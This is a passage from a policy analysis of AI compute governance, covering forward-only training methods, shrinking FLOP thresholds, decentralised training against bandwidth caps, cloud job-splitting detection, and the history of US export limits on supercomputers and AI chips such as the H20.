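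Experts believed the hypothesis for 27 years because many people had tried and failed to refute it. The belief that nobody can train a good model with little computation rests on the same kind of evidence, so regulators have reason to be cautious about it. Claimed proofs can also be wrong. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, rejected a published argument that satisfiability puzzles need almost exhaustive search, because it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

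Algorithms for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, have changed too. The standard method takes about n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) lists a method from OpenAI that takes little more than n^2.25. For matrices with 16,384 rows, that would be about 1,400 times fewer operations if the constant factors were equal. They probably aren't equal, since earlier methods with very low exponents had constants so large that they were useless on real matrices. But Hong and Kung's minimum for data movement, described earlier, applies only to the standard method, so it would not limit a chip that used a different one.

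### Training without a backward pass

If a regulator allowed chips to run models but not to train them, existing AI services could continue, but nobody could make a stronger model. The regulator would need to tell training from inference, and the obvious sign is the backward pass, which ordinary training needs and inference does not.

Take a model with only two weights, 3 and 0.5. It multiplies its input by the first and the result by the second, so an input of 2 becomes 6 and then 3. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is (3 − 5)² = 4. The backward pass starts from this error and works back to find how quickly it would change with each weight:

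1. For the output, the rate is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4.
2. The second weight multiplies 6, so its rate is −4 × 6 = −24.
3. The value 6 passes through a weight of 0.5, so its rate is −4 × 0.5 = −2.
4. The first weight multiplies the input, 2, so its rate is −2 × 2 = −4.

Both weights have negative rates, so raising them reduces the error. Moving each weight by a hundredth of its rate gives 3.04 and 0.74. The output rises to about 4.5 and the error falls to 0.25. In a language model, these steps become the two extra matrix multiplications described at the start. The chip also needs a lot of memory to keep the intermediate values, like the 6 here, until the backward pass reaches them.

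A program can also find the rates by running the model forwards and measuring how the error changes. If it raises both weights by a tiny amount d, the error changes by −28d, which gives a first estimate of −28 for each weight. If it raises the first weight and lowers the second, the error changes by +20d, which gives estimates of 20 and −20. Each estimate is poor, and the second has the wrong sign for the first weight. But the estimates average to −4 for the first weight and −24 for the second, exactly the rates the backward pass found. A model with billions of weights has far too many combinations of raised and lowered weights to try them all, so the program tries random ones and accepts an approximate average.

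In 2023, Malladi and colleagues applied this idea to language models with MeZO, a method that makes two forward runs per update. They used it for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a particular task. On a single 80-gigabyte A100, MeZO could tune a model with 30 billion weights, while ordinary training ran out of memory above 2.7 billion. The tuned models were no better than those from existing methods.

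Later work tries many random changes per update, an approach called evolution strategies. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. For each update, they made 30 variants of the model by adding small random numbers to every weight. They scored each variant on the same questions, then moved the weights towards the changes that scored above average and away from the others. The task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, for example 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The table compares the percentage of correct answers with the best result from reinforcement learning, the usual method for this kind of tuning.

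| Model | Before tuning | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Both methods had the same number of attempts at the questions, and evolution strategies usually needed less than a fifth of them to match reinforcement learning. If anything, the comparison favored reinforcement learning, because Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings for each reinforcement-learning run but used one set of settings for all their evolution-strategies runs. But Countdown is a narrow test, and their only other task was training a model to give short answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution strategies because it scored how a model's answer to a question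 related to its answer to a separate question about its own knowledge, and ordinary training cannot compute rates across two separate inputs.

### Training from scratch

Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained with backward passes. A ban on training would matter much less if forward runs could also produce that original model. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows et al., 2025) goes furthest in this direction. Its method, EGGROLL, builds each random change to a matrix from two thin matrices, so thousands of variants can share most of their arithmetic. This made evolution strategies about a hundred times faster for models with billions of weights, and training ran at up to 91% of the speed of pure inference.

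They used it to train a small language model from scratch, with six layers, a width of 256 and 8-bit integer weights. The model probably has only a few million weights. With 1,048,576 variants per update, its prediction error on new text was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a model of a standard design trained with backward passes. The result is impressive, but the two models had different designs, and the backward-pass model used a basic training method that large developers have mostly replaced.

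The number of variants is the main obstacle. Each update used 16 pieces of text, so at least 65,536 variants processed each piece. Each variant takes 2 FLOP per weight per token, while ordinary training takes 6 in total, so an update takes about 22,000 times as much arithmetic. The difference in running time would be smaller in that experiment, because 8-bit arithmetic is fast and 16 short texts leave a GPU mostly idle during ordinary training. A frontier developer already keeps its chips busy, so it would have little idle capacity to use. If the factor of 22,000 applied to the 96-day run on 30,000 chips, the run would take about 5,800 years.

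Nobody has shown that it would apply. Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 variants for models about a thousand times larger, so the number does not simply grow with the number of weights. But they started from trained models, and Sarkar and colleagues found that training from scratch needs large populations, which rules out methods like MeZO. The published experiments therefore show that forward-only methods can adjust a capable model with little compute, but not that anybody could create a frontier model this way.

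### How much of training is already inference?

Even ordinary training now includes a good deal of inference. In reinforcement learning, the model runs inference to write several answers to each question, a program scores them, and a backward pass makes the better answers more likely. In GRPO, one of the two methods that Qiu and colleagues compared with their own, the model wrote 8 or 30 answers to each question.

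Each token of an answer takes 2 FLOP per weight to generate and 6 to train on, so inference does a quarter of the arithmetic. It can take much more than a quarter of the time, because memory bandwidth limits generation. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-weight model on an H100, each generation step took 4.8 milliseconds. If the model generates 30 answers at once, that is 0.16 milliseconds per token. Training on a token takes about 0.05 milliseconds, so the chip spends about 77% of its time on inference. With 128 answers at once, the share falls to 44%. GRPO compares answers within a group, so the answers to a question that the model gets right every time, or wrong every time, provide nothing to train on.

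This stage of training can matter a great deal. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, distinguishes it from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. Anthropic tested the models under different conditions, so small gaps in these scores mean little.

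A chip that blocked only backward passes would therefore allow much of a reinforcement-learning run and all of a run that used evolution strategies. The regulator could instead look for changes to the weights, which forward-only training still has to make. In Gargiulo and Kulp's power recordings, the weight update was the clearest sign of training. Hardware with its weights wired in, like the HC1, would prevent changes to those weights.

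A third approach is to classify work by its purpose. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing, with labels such as research, inference for customers and inference for internal use. In their example, research on new capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. They judge that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. This might work for large companies that accept auditors, but it could not work inside a chip, because a chip performs the same multiplications whether the answer goes to a customer or into the next round of training.

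### The shrinking training run

A developer doesn't need an unusual method to get under a limit on computation, because ordinary training keeps getting more efficient. Better model designs, data and training recipes all reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability. To measure this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the example run shrinks quickly:

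| Years from now | FLOP for the same ability | Time on 30,000 chips | Chips to finish in 96 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 96 days | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 16 days | 5,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 days | 830 |

Cheaper chips alone would take 9 to 15 years to offset a 100-fold slowdown, by the earlier estimate. If efficiency also improved sixfold each year, the cost of the same model would fall about ninefold each year, offsetting the slowdown in about two years.

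Several laws use training computation to decide which models to regulate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in an American export framework of the time. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the detail that many used "considerably less" and notes that the figures include reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replies there that the statement covers most of the models, so the very largest may have used more.

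Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone could miss strong models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. At a rate of sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold compensates for only about 15 months of progress.

Epoch AI also expects any fixed threshold to cover more models over time, because developers keep spending more on computation. Raising the threshold keeps the number manageable but lets through models as capable as those that first caused concern, while lowering it catches those models along with many others. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended updating thresholds and using them only to select models for closer examination. A government can update a threshold written into law, but not one fixed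 in the FLOP counters of chips already sold.

### Does efficiency close the gap?

Efficiency gains also help developers with more hardware. If two developers use the same algorithms and one has 100 times the other's computation, a sixfold improvement leaves the ratio at 100. The leaders are also still buying more computation. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) finds that OpenAI's spending on computation is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold.

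Gains from better algorithms may even favour the larger developer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a new model design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Researchers also need computation to test ideas for improvements. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45. In this model, a developer with the same staff as a rival but a hundredth of the research computation would progress about an eighth as fast.

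That disadvantage largely disappears if the smaller developer can copy published or leaked methods. The remaining gap is also shorter than the 2.9 years estimated earlier. With training computation growing fivefold a year and everyone's efficiency growing sixfold, the frontier's effective computation grows thirtyfold a year, so a developer with a hundredth of it is about 16 months behind.

According to backslashN, more efficient training undermines proposals for international agreements that would require monitoring of every large cluster of chips but let developers share their algorithms openly. Each shared improvement would reduce the number of chips a secret project needed, until the project could use a cluster too small to be monitored.

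## Can many permitted machines replace one forbidden machine?

A developer who cannot use one large cluster could try to combine many small ones. In the 1990s, when American export rules restricted supercomputers, engineers were already linking ordinary computers into clusters, and the US Air Force later built a supercomputer out of PlayStation 3 game consoles. How well this works depends on how much of the job the machines can do at the same time and how much data they have to exchange.

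### The part that cannot be divided

In parallel computing, several processors work on different parts of a job at once. Suppose a job takes one machine 100 hours, and 5 of those hours consist of steps that must follow one another. With 100 machines, the other 95 hours shrink to 0.95, so the job takes 5.95 hours. That is about 17 times faster, not 100 times. A million machines would still need just over 5 hours, so the speed-up can never reach 20. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. If a fraction s of the job cannot be divided, then N machines give:

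speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Training a model requires a sequence of updates to its weights, which machines cannot make in parallel because each update starts from the weights that the last one produced. Machines can divide the work within an update by sharing out its batch, the text that the model processes for that update. According to the figures in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, took about 235,000 updates with 63 million tokens in each. Bigger batches would give the machines more to share, but beyond a certain size the extra text hardly improves the update.

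This limit is loose for today's models because a batch of 63 million tokens can keep many chips busy, but it tightens as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a future model trained on 2,000 trillion tokens and extrapolates a maximum useful batch of 1.1 billion tokens. The run would need 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds to finish in 100 days.

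### Time spent exchanging data

The most common way to divide training among machines is to give each one a full copy of the model and a share of the batch. Each machine runs a backward pass on its share to compute gradients, the rates at which the loss changes with each weight. The machines then average their gradients so that every copy makes the same update.

The gradients of a model with 70 billion weights take up 140 GB at two bytes each. The table shows how long it takes to send them once over links of different speeds, and how long the exchanges would take in a run with 235,000 updates.

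| Link | Speed | One exchange | 235,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast data-centre network | 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) | 2.8 seconds | 8 days |
| Proposed cap between groups of chips | 1 GB/s | 140 seconds | 1 year |
| Typical home upload | 60 Mb/s | 5 hours | 139 years |
| Stricter proposed cap | 1 Mb/s | 13 days | 8,300 years |

These are minimum times, because the usual way of averaging gradients sends about twice as much data. Data centres hide much of the delay by calculating and communicating at the same time. They also keep the heaviest traffic on the fastest links, which carry hundreds of gigabytes a second inside a server. But in *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Epoch AI expects moving data to limit training beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 200 times the size of the 96-day example run.

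### DeepSeek-V3 and slower links

DeepSeek trained its model on the H800, the chip with slower links that Nvidia made for China after the 2022 export rule. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how the slower links affected the design. Developers often split each matrix multiplication among several chips, which have to combine their partial answers in every layer of the model. DeepSeek avoided this by giving different chips different layers and different "experts", parts of the model that each process only some of the tokens. It also limited how many servers each token could be sent to.

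The restriction therefore changed how DeepSeek trained the model but did not prevent the training. It was a mild restriction, though. The H800's links still carried hundreds of gigabytes a second, so DeepSeek-V3 provides little evidence about what a cap of 1 GB/s would do.

### Fixed groups of chips

That lower cap comes from a proposal to let chips communicate quickly only within a fixed group, or pod. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* traces the proposal to a US Commerce Department request for comment, which suggested limiting communication outside an authorised pod to less than 1 GB/s. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a looser version that replaces fixed pods with an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect or on their total bandwidth.

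A pod of 1,000 H100s working alone would need about eight years for the training run that 30,000 of them can finish in 96 days. Ordinary inference would hardly slow down, provided the model fitted inside a pod, because text requires far less data than gradients. At four bytes per token, even a 1 Mb/s link carries about 30,000 tokens a second.

The stricter cap of 1 Mb/s comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which suggests special networking equipment with a physical switch between 1 Mb/s and 400 Gb/s. Inspectors could check the switch with security cameras, without learning what the chips were computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* predicts that limits on cables and buildings would be quick to introduce, but they depend on continued inspection. Limits built into the chips would be harder to evade but would probably take years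 to develop.

Both caps rest on the assumption that chips in a large training run must exchange a lot of data. Researchers have been reducing that amount quickly.

### Training with fewer exchanges

In 2023 Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. According to Epoch AI, the sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. For the run in the table, that would reduce 235,000 exchanges to 470. These would take 18 hours instead of a year at 1 GB/s, but still nearly 17 years at 1 Mb/s.

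DiLoCo works less well as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, a scale nobody has tested, matching a central run would take about six times the computation.

Developers can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed example, a model with 72 billion weights trained over the internet by participants who could join and leave freely. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Participants trained separately for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, then sent only the largest changes, rounded to two bits each, and carried the rest over to later rounds. This shrank each update by a factor of 146, from 288 GB to about 2 GB.

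A cap of 1 GB/s would barely have affected this run. Each participant would have needed 2 seconds to send its update and about 40 seconds to receive the 19 others. At 1 Mb/s, sending the update from 20 minutes of training would have taken over four hours, and receiving the others would have taken more than three days. The stricter cap would therefore stop this method, at least with today's compression.

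Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. They give a download limit of 500 Mb/s for each "node". At that speed, receiving 19 updates of 2 GB should take about 10 minutes, so the limit probably applied to each chip rather than each participant. With a 10-minute wait, the chips would spend about 67% of the time computing.

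A different approach divides the model, so that each machine holds only a few layers and passes its results to the next. No machine needs enough memory for the whole model. Avraham and colleagues used this method to train Pluralis-8B over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of which had consumer GPUs. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Compression reduced the data passed between layers about a hundredfold.

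This method works better for larger models. Doubling a model's width roughly doubles the data that passes between layers but quadruples the arithmetic, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. A fixed cap on bandwidth would therefore slow a large model less than a small one, which is the opposite of what a regulator wants.

The table compares the main runs. The FLOP column uses the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token.

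| Run | Weights | Tokens | Machines | FLOP | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 sites, 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² | computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | up to 20 participants at a time, at least 8 B200s each | 4.8 × 10²³ | computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines | 2.6 × 10²² | 63% of a central cluster's output per unit of computing power |
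| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s in 5 data centres | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 65% of a central cluster's speed |

The efficiency figures measure different things. A chip can be computing nearly all the time and still work slowly, so the 94.5% for Covenant-72B does not mean it was more efficient than Pluralis-8B. Orion-100B has the most weights, but its developers stopped training after two days to save money, so it shows only that the method runs at that size. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the run reached 65% of a central cluster's speed during the training phases. The machines also spent about 18% of the time synchronising, so the overall figure was probably nearer 53%.

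Covenant-72B is the most capable of these models. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. LLaMA-2-70B did better on several other tests. In his newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes Covenant-72B as a model people "would’ve been pleased to play with in 2023 or 2024".

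### How far behind is decentralised training?

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest frontier runs. Their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, runs over the internet would catch up in about five and a half years.

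Epoch AI doubts that decentralised developers will reach the frontier this decade, mainly because somebody has to supply the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, lets people donate computer time to simulate proteins. At its peak, it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, a fifth of the example run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The Bitcoin network, whose members earn money for taking part, has about $30 billion of equipment. From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their present size, a range that includes the example run.

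If the frontier's effective computation grows thirtyfold a year, as estimated earlier, a thousandfold gap in computation puts a project with equally good methods about two years behind. That is roughly consistent with Clark's judgement of Covenant-72B. The gap in computation may be smaller than Epoch AI's comparison suggests. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOP, at most about 200 times as much as Covenant-72B, so better methods and data must account for much of the difference in ability between them.

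Besides volunteers, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) considers the largest cloud companies, which could link their own data centres to train a model across many sites. Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-weight model across two sites 1,000 km apart.

Epoch AI modelled a much larger training run, using 10 gigawatts of power at 23 American sites joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The sites would exchange gradients after every update, as in ordinary training. This would add at most 5 days to a 100-day run, and the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what the data centres would cost to build. A rule that limited only the size of each site would therefore hinder such a run only slightly. A cap on bandwidth between sites would hinder it far more, because the design needs about 750,000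 GB/s between neighbouring sites.

### Splitting a job among cloud providers

A developer could also rent the machines, using several accounts or companies so that no single job looks large enough to report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a bank transfer to stay below the amount banks must report.

A developer can split a large training run into smaller jobs that run one after another, each starting from the weights that the last one saved. This adds almost no work for the developer, because large training runs already stop and restart. Meta's Llama 3 405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. The jobs can also run at the same time and exchange updates, as in DiLoCo. In either case, the developer might disguise them as other work.

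Seferis and Fist argue that cloud providers could detect all of this with information they mostly collect already:

1. Providers flag any job with a large total of operations, a high speed or a high rate of data exchange between machines. For the total, Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of a 10²⁶ reporting threshold.
2. They add up each customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another, including jobs at other providers.
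3. They add up flagged jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.
4. If a total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years, an inspector investigates.

For example, 50 jobs of 2 × 10²⁴ operations would each be flagged, and together they would reach 10²⁶. Disguising a job does not help much against this test, because a developer can add fake activity but cannot remove the computation that training needs. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants a model within about 18 months. They count the method as successful if it delays secret training by three years or more, even if it does not prevent it, because the most advanced models will have improved by then.

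They identify one case where the method fails, which is when jobs exchange almost no data. For instance, developers might train a model's experts separately and combine them at the end. Researchers have tried this only on models far smaller than the frontier. If it worked at full size, developers could train a frontier model through jobs that look unrelated.

Seferis and Fist based their assessment of low-communication training on experiments with models of up to a billion weights. The later Covenant-72B is far larger, but their main point still holds. Each participant in the Covenant-72B training run sent about 2 GB and received up to 37 GB about every 21 minutes, a regular pattern that a provider could notice.

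Their other assumptions are easier to doubt. The method works only if fewer than ten providers are capable of frontier training, and if those providers check who their customers are and share what they find. Seferis and Fist consider this technically easy but politically difficult, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to cooperate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that customers can move to countries with weaker rules, and that providers cannot see chips a developer owns. Providers cannot see gaming PCs in people's homes either, so the method would miss most of the machines behind a run like Pluralis-8B.

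*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends tracking chips, examining companies' accounts and encouraging whistleblowers for hardware outside the cloud. It also proposes defining a regulated cluster by its memory as well as its computing power.

### Which jobs divide well?

Many machines can split the work of trying encryption keys almost perfectly. Each machine takes a different range of keys and needs to report only if it finds the right one. Drawing the frames of an animated film and answering questions from many users also divide well, because each frame or answer can be produced separately. At its peak, Folding@home was faster than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined, but only on work that could be split into separate pieces.

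Reinforcement learning is easier to split among machines than the earlier stages of training, because much of it consists of generating answers. Distant machines can generate them with a slightly outdated copy of the model while another group of machines updates the weights. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project, spread this work over more than 800 machines, and the machines generating answers used four times as much computation as those doing the training.

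Jobs are hard to divide among machines if they consist of many short steps that each need the result of the last. A game running at 60 frames a second has about 17 milliseconds to draw each frame. A message can take tens or hundreds of milliseconds to cross the internet and return, so distant machines cannot pass parts of a frame back and forth in time. Dividing the work among distant machines is also a hard way to speed up a single answer from a language model, because each token depends on the ones before it. Weather forecasts need fast links between machines, since the weather in each region depends on its neighbours at every step.

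A ban on powerful single machines is therefore most effective against work that needs an immediate result or constant communication. It achieves little against key searches unless it also limits how many weaker machines people can buy. Training used to need constant communication, but that is changing. The efficiency figures above correspond to slowdown factors of roughly 1.1 to 2, which a well-funded developer could easily tolerate. The loss of quality when training across many sites would increase the slowdown.

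Dividing a training run does not reduce the total computation, so the developer still has to obtain the chips. To prevent a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a regulator would have to limit how many chips one project can use, wherever they are, or keep the links between them closer to 1 Mb/s than to 1 GB/s.

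## What have export limits on computer performance achieved?

The performance limits in American export law restrict the speed of exported hardware, not the programs run on it. A Chinese company that buys a permitted chip may run any program on it, including a training run. Officials limit speed because they expect the work they fear to require it. (The cryptography rules of the 1990s differed because they covered products for one kind of computation.) A speed limit works only if the job is impractical on slower machines and the buyer cannot get faster ones elsewhere. The United States has tried this approach twice, with supercomputers in the 1990s and with AI chips since 2022.

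### How regulators measure speed

In the 1990s American regulators rated computers by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For a single processor that does R million operations a second on numbers L bits long, the rating was:

performance = R × (1/3 + L/96)

The bracket equals 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit ones, so operations on shorter numbers counted for less. If several processors shared a memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others counted at three-quarters. Four such processors, each doing 500 million 64-bit operations a second, therefore rated 500 + 3 × 375 = 1,625 MTOPS.

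The formula left out how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory. Experts who met in 1997 found that a machine's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. In 2006 the United States switched to adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops:

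APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here R is a processor's speed in trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other kind. A non-vector processor doing 0.01 trillion operations per second scored 0.003, so a computer needed 250 of them to reach the original limit of 0.75. The limit has since risen to 70.

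APP suits scientific simulations, which often need 64-bit numbers, but it is a poor measure of AI chips. The H100's 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second add nothing to its score. For AI chips, regulators therefore use total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × b

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulates a chip can do per second, and b is the bit length of the numbers. A multiply-accumulate is two operations, a multiplication and then an addition, so the formula includes a 2. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its highest score is used. The table applies the formula to Nvidia's published speeds.

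| Chip | Bit length | Trillion operations a second | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.3 times the threshold |
| H100 | 8 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 times the threshold |
| H20 | 16 | 148 | 2,368 | about half |
| H20 | 8 | 296 | 2,368 | about half |

Multiplying by the bit length stops a maker from lowering its score by quoting speeds for longer numbers. It also means that two 8-bit operations add as much to TPP as one 16-bit operation.

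### Supercomputers and the rising threshold

An export policy from January 1996 sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there needed a licence for any computer above 7,000 MTOPS, and military buyers needed one for any computer of 2,000 MTOPS or more. Computers soon exceeded these limits. The civilian limit reached 20,000 MTOPS in 2000, and that August the government set a single limit of 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers in the tier.

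Officials set the threshold at 28,000 MTOPS because they expected computers with eight processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available by early 2001, and they considered such common machines impossible to control. The needs of weapons designers hardly affected the choice. GAO pointed out that a Pentagon-sponsored study had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's report to Congress discussed only 22 of them.

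In January 2002 the government raised the limit again, to 190,000 MTOPS, predicting that machines with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available. GAO later found that only one of the ten companies it surveyed had such a machine, and called the decision "analytically weak", IT World Canada reported. The limit had risen 27-fold in six years. By 2004 many new desktop computers were fast enough that they would have needed a licence as supercomputers in 1996. Most rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress.

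Export limits have sometimes applied to consumer products. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was fast enough to need an export licence for about 50 countries. Apple made a television advertisement that showed the computer surrounded by tanks and boasted that the American government had classified it as a weapon. The government soon raised the limit above the computer's performance. In 2000 Japan's trade ministry decided that the graphics hardware in Sony's PlayStation 2 might help to guide missiles. Under Japanese export law, anybody taking more than 50,000 yen's worth of the equipment abroad needed a permit. A console cost 39,800 yen, so travellers needed a permit to take more than one.

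Buyers could also get around the limit by linking machines that were each below it. GAO reported in December 2000 that engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new threshold. One cluster pictured in the report was at a research centre in India, a third-tier country. GAO concluded that the export control system was "ineffective" because it controlled individual machines. It advised convening experts to look for alternatives, but the Commerce and Defense departments said they were already studying the problem.

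Clusters were an imperfect substitute. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to run, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. The limits probably made some foreign laboratories spend more time and effort. Nobody measured how much, because the government had never assessed which countries could use which military applications.

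It is also doubtful that designing nuclear weapons, the most feared use of exported computers, required such fast machines. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and that many experts thought ordinary commercial computers were good enough for the task. Simulating a nuclear explosion takes more computation, but it also takes secret data from real tests, which few countries have. A supercomputer could help those countries replace some tests and hide their progress. The speed limit was therefore most relevant to countries like Russia and China that already had nuclear weapons.

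### Chips built to fit the rules

The October 2022 rule applied only to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 GB/s in total. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. The A800 and H800, Nvidia's versions for China, had essentially the same processors with slower links. The H800, on which DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, had 3.3 times the threshold TPP but needed no licence.

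A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, tightened them. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the condition on links, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. BIS also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a maker could avoid the limit by replacing one chip scoring 16,000 with four small chips scoring 4,000 each. If each small chip measured 200 mm², its density would be 20. The revised rule covers any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so all four would need licences. A further band covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

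| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links (GB/s) | Needs a licence under 2022 rule | Needs a licence under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | no | yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | no | no |

Nvidia responded with the H20, which falls 1.3% below the performance threshold of 2,400 and 9% below the density threshold of 3.2. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the arithmetic circuitry switched off. The idle area still counts in the density calculation, which keeps the density low. The revised rule no longer limited links, so Nvidia restored them to full speed.

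The rule also did not limit memory bandwidth, and the H20 can fetch about 4 trillion bytes a second, more than the H100's 3.35 trillion. By the formula used earlier for Llama 3.1 8B, an H20 needs 4.0 milliseconds to fetch the weights for each decode step, against 4.8 on an H100. The H20 is slower at processing a 4,096-token prompt, which takes about 440 milliseconds of arithmetic, against 66 on the H100. The example training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 200,000 H20s instead of 30,000 H100s to finish in 96 days. So the rule made training considerably more expensive, but China could still buy a chip that generated answers slightly faster than the banned one. Ning and Wentzlaff found the same weakness when they searched compliant designs.

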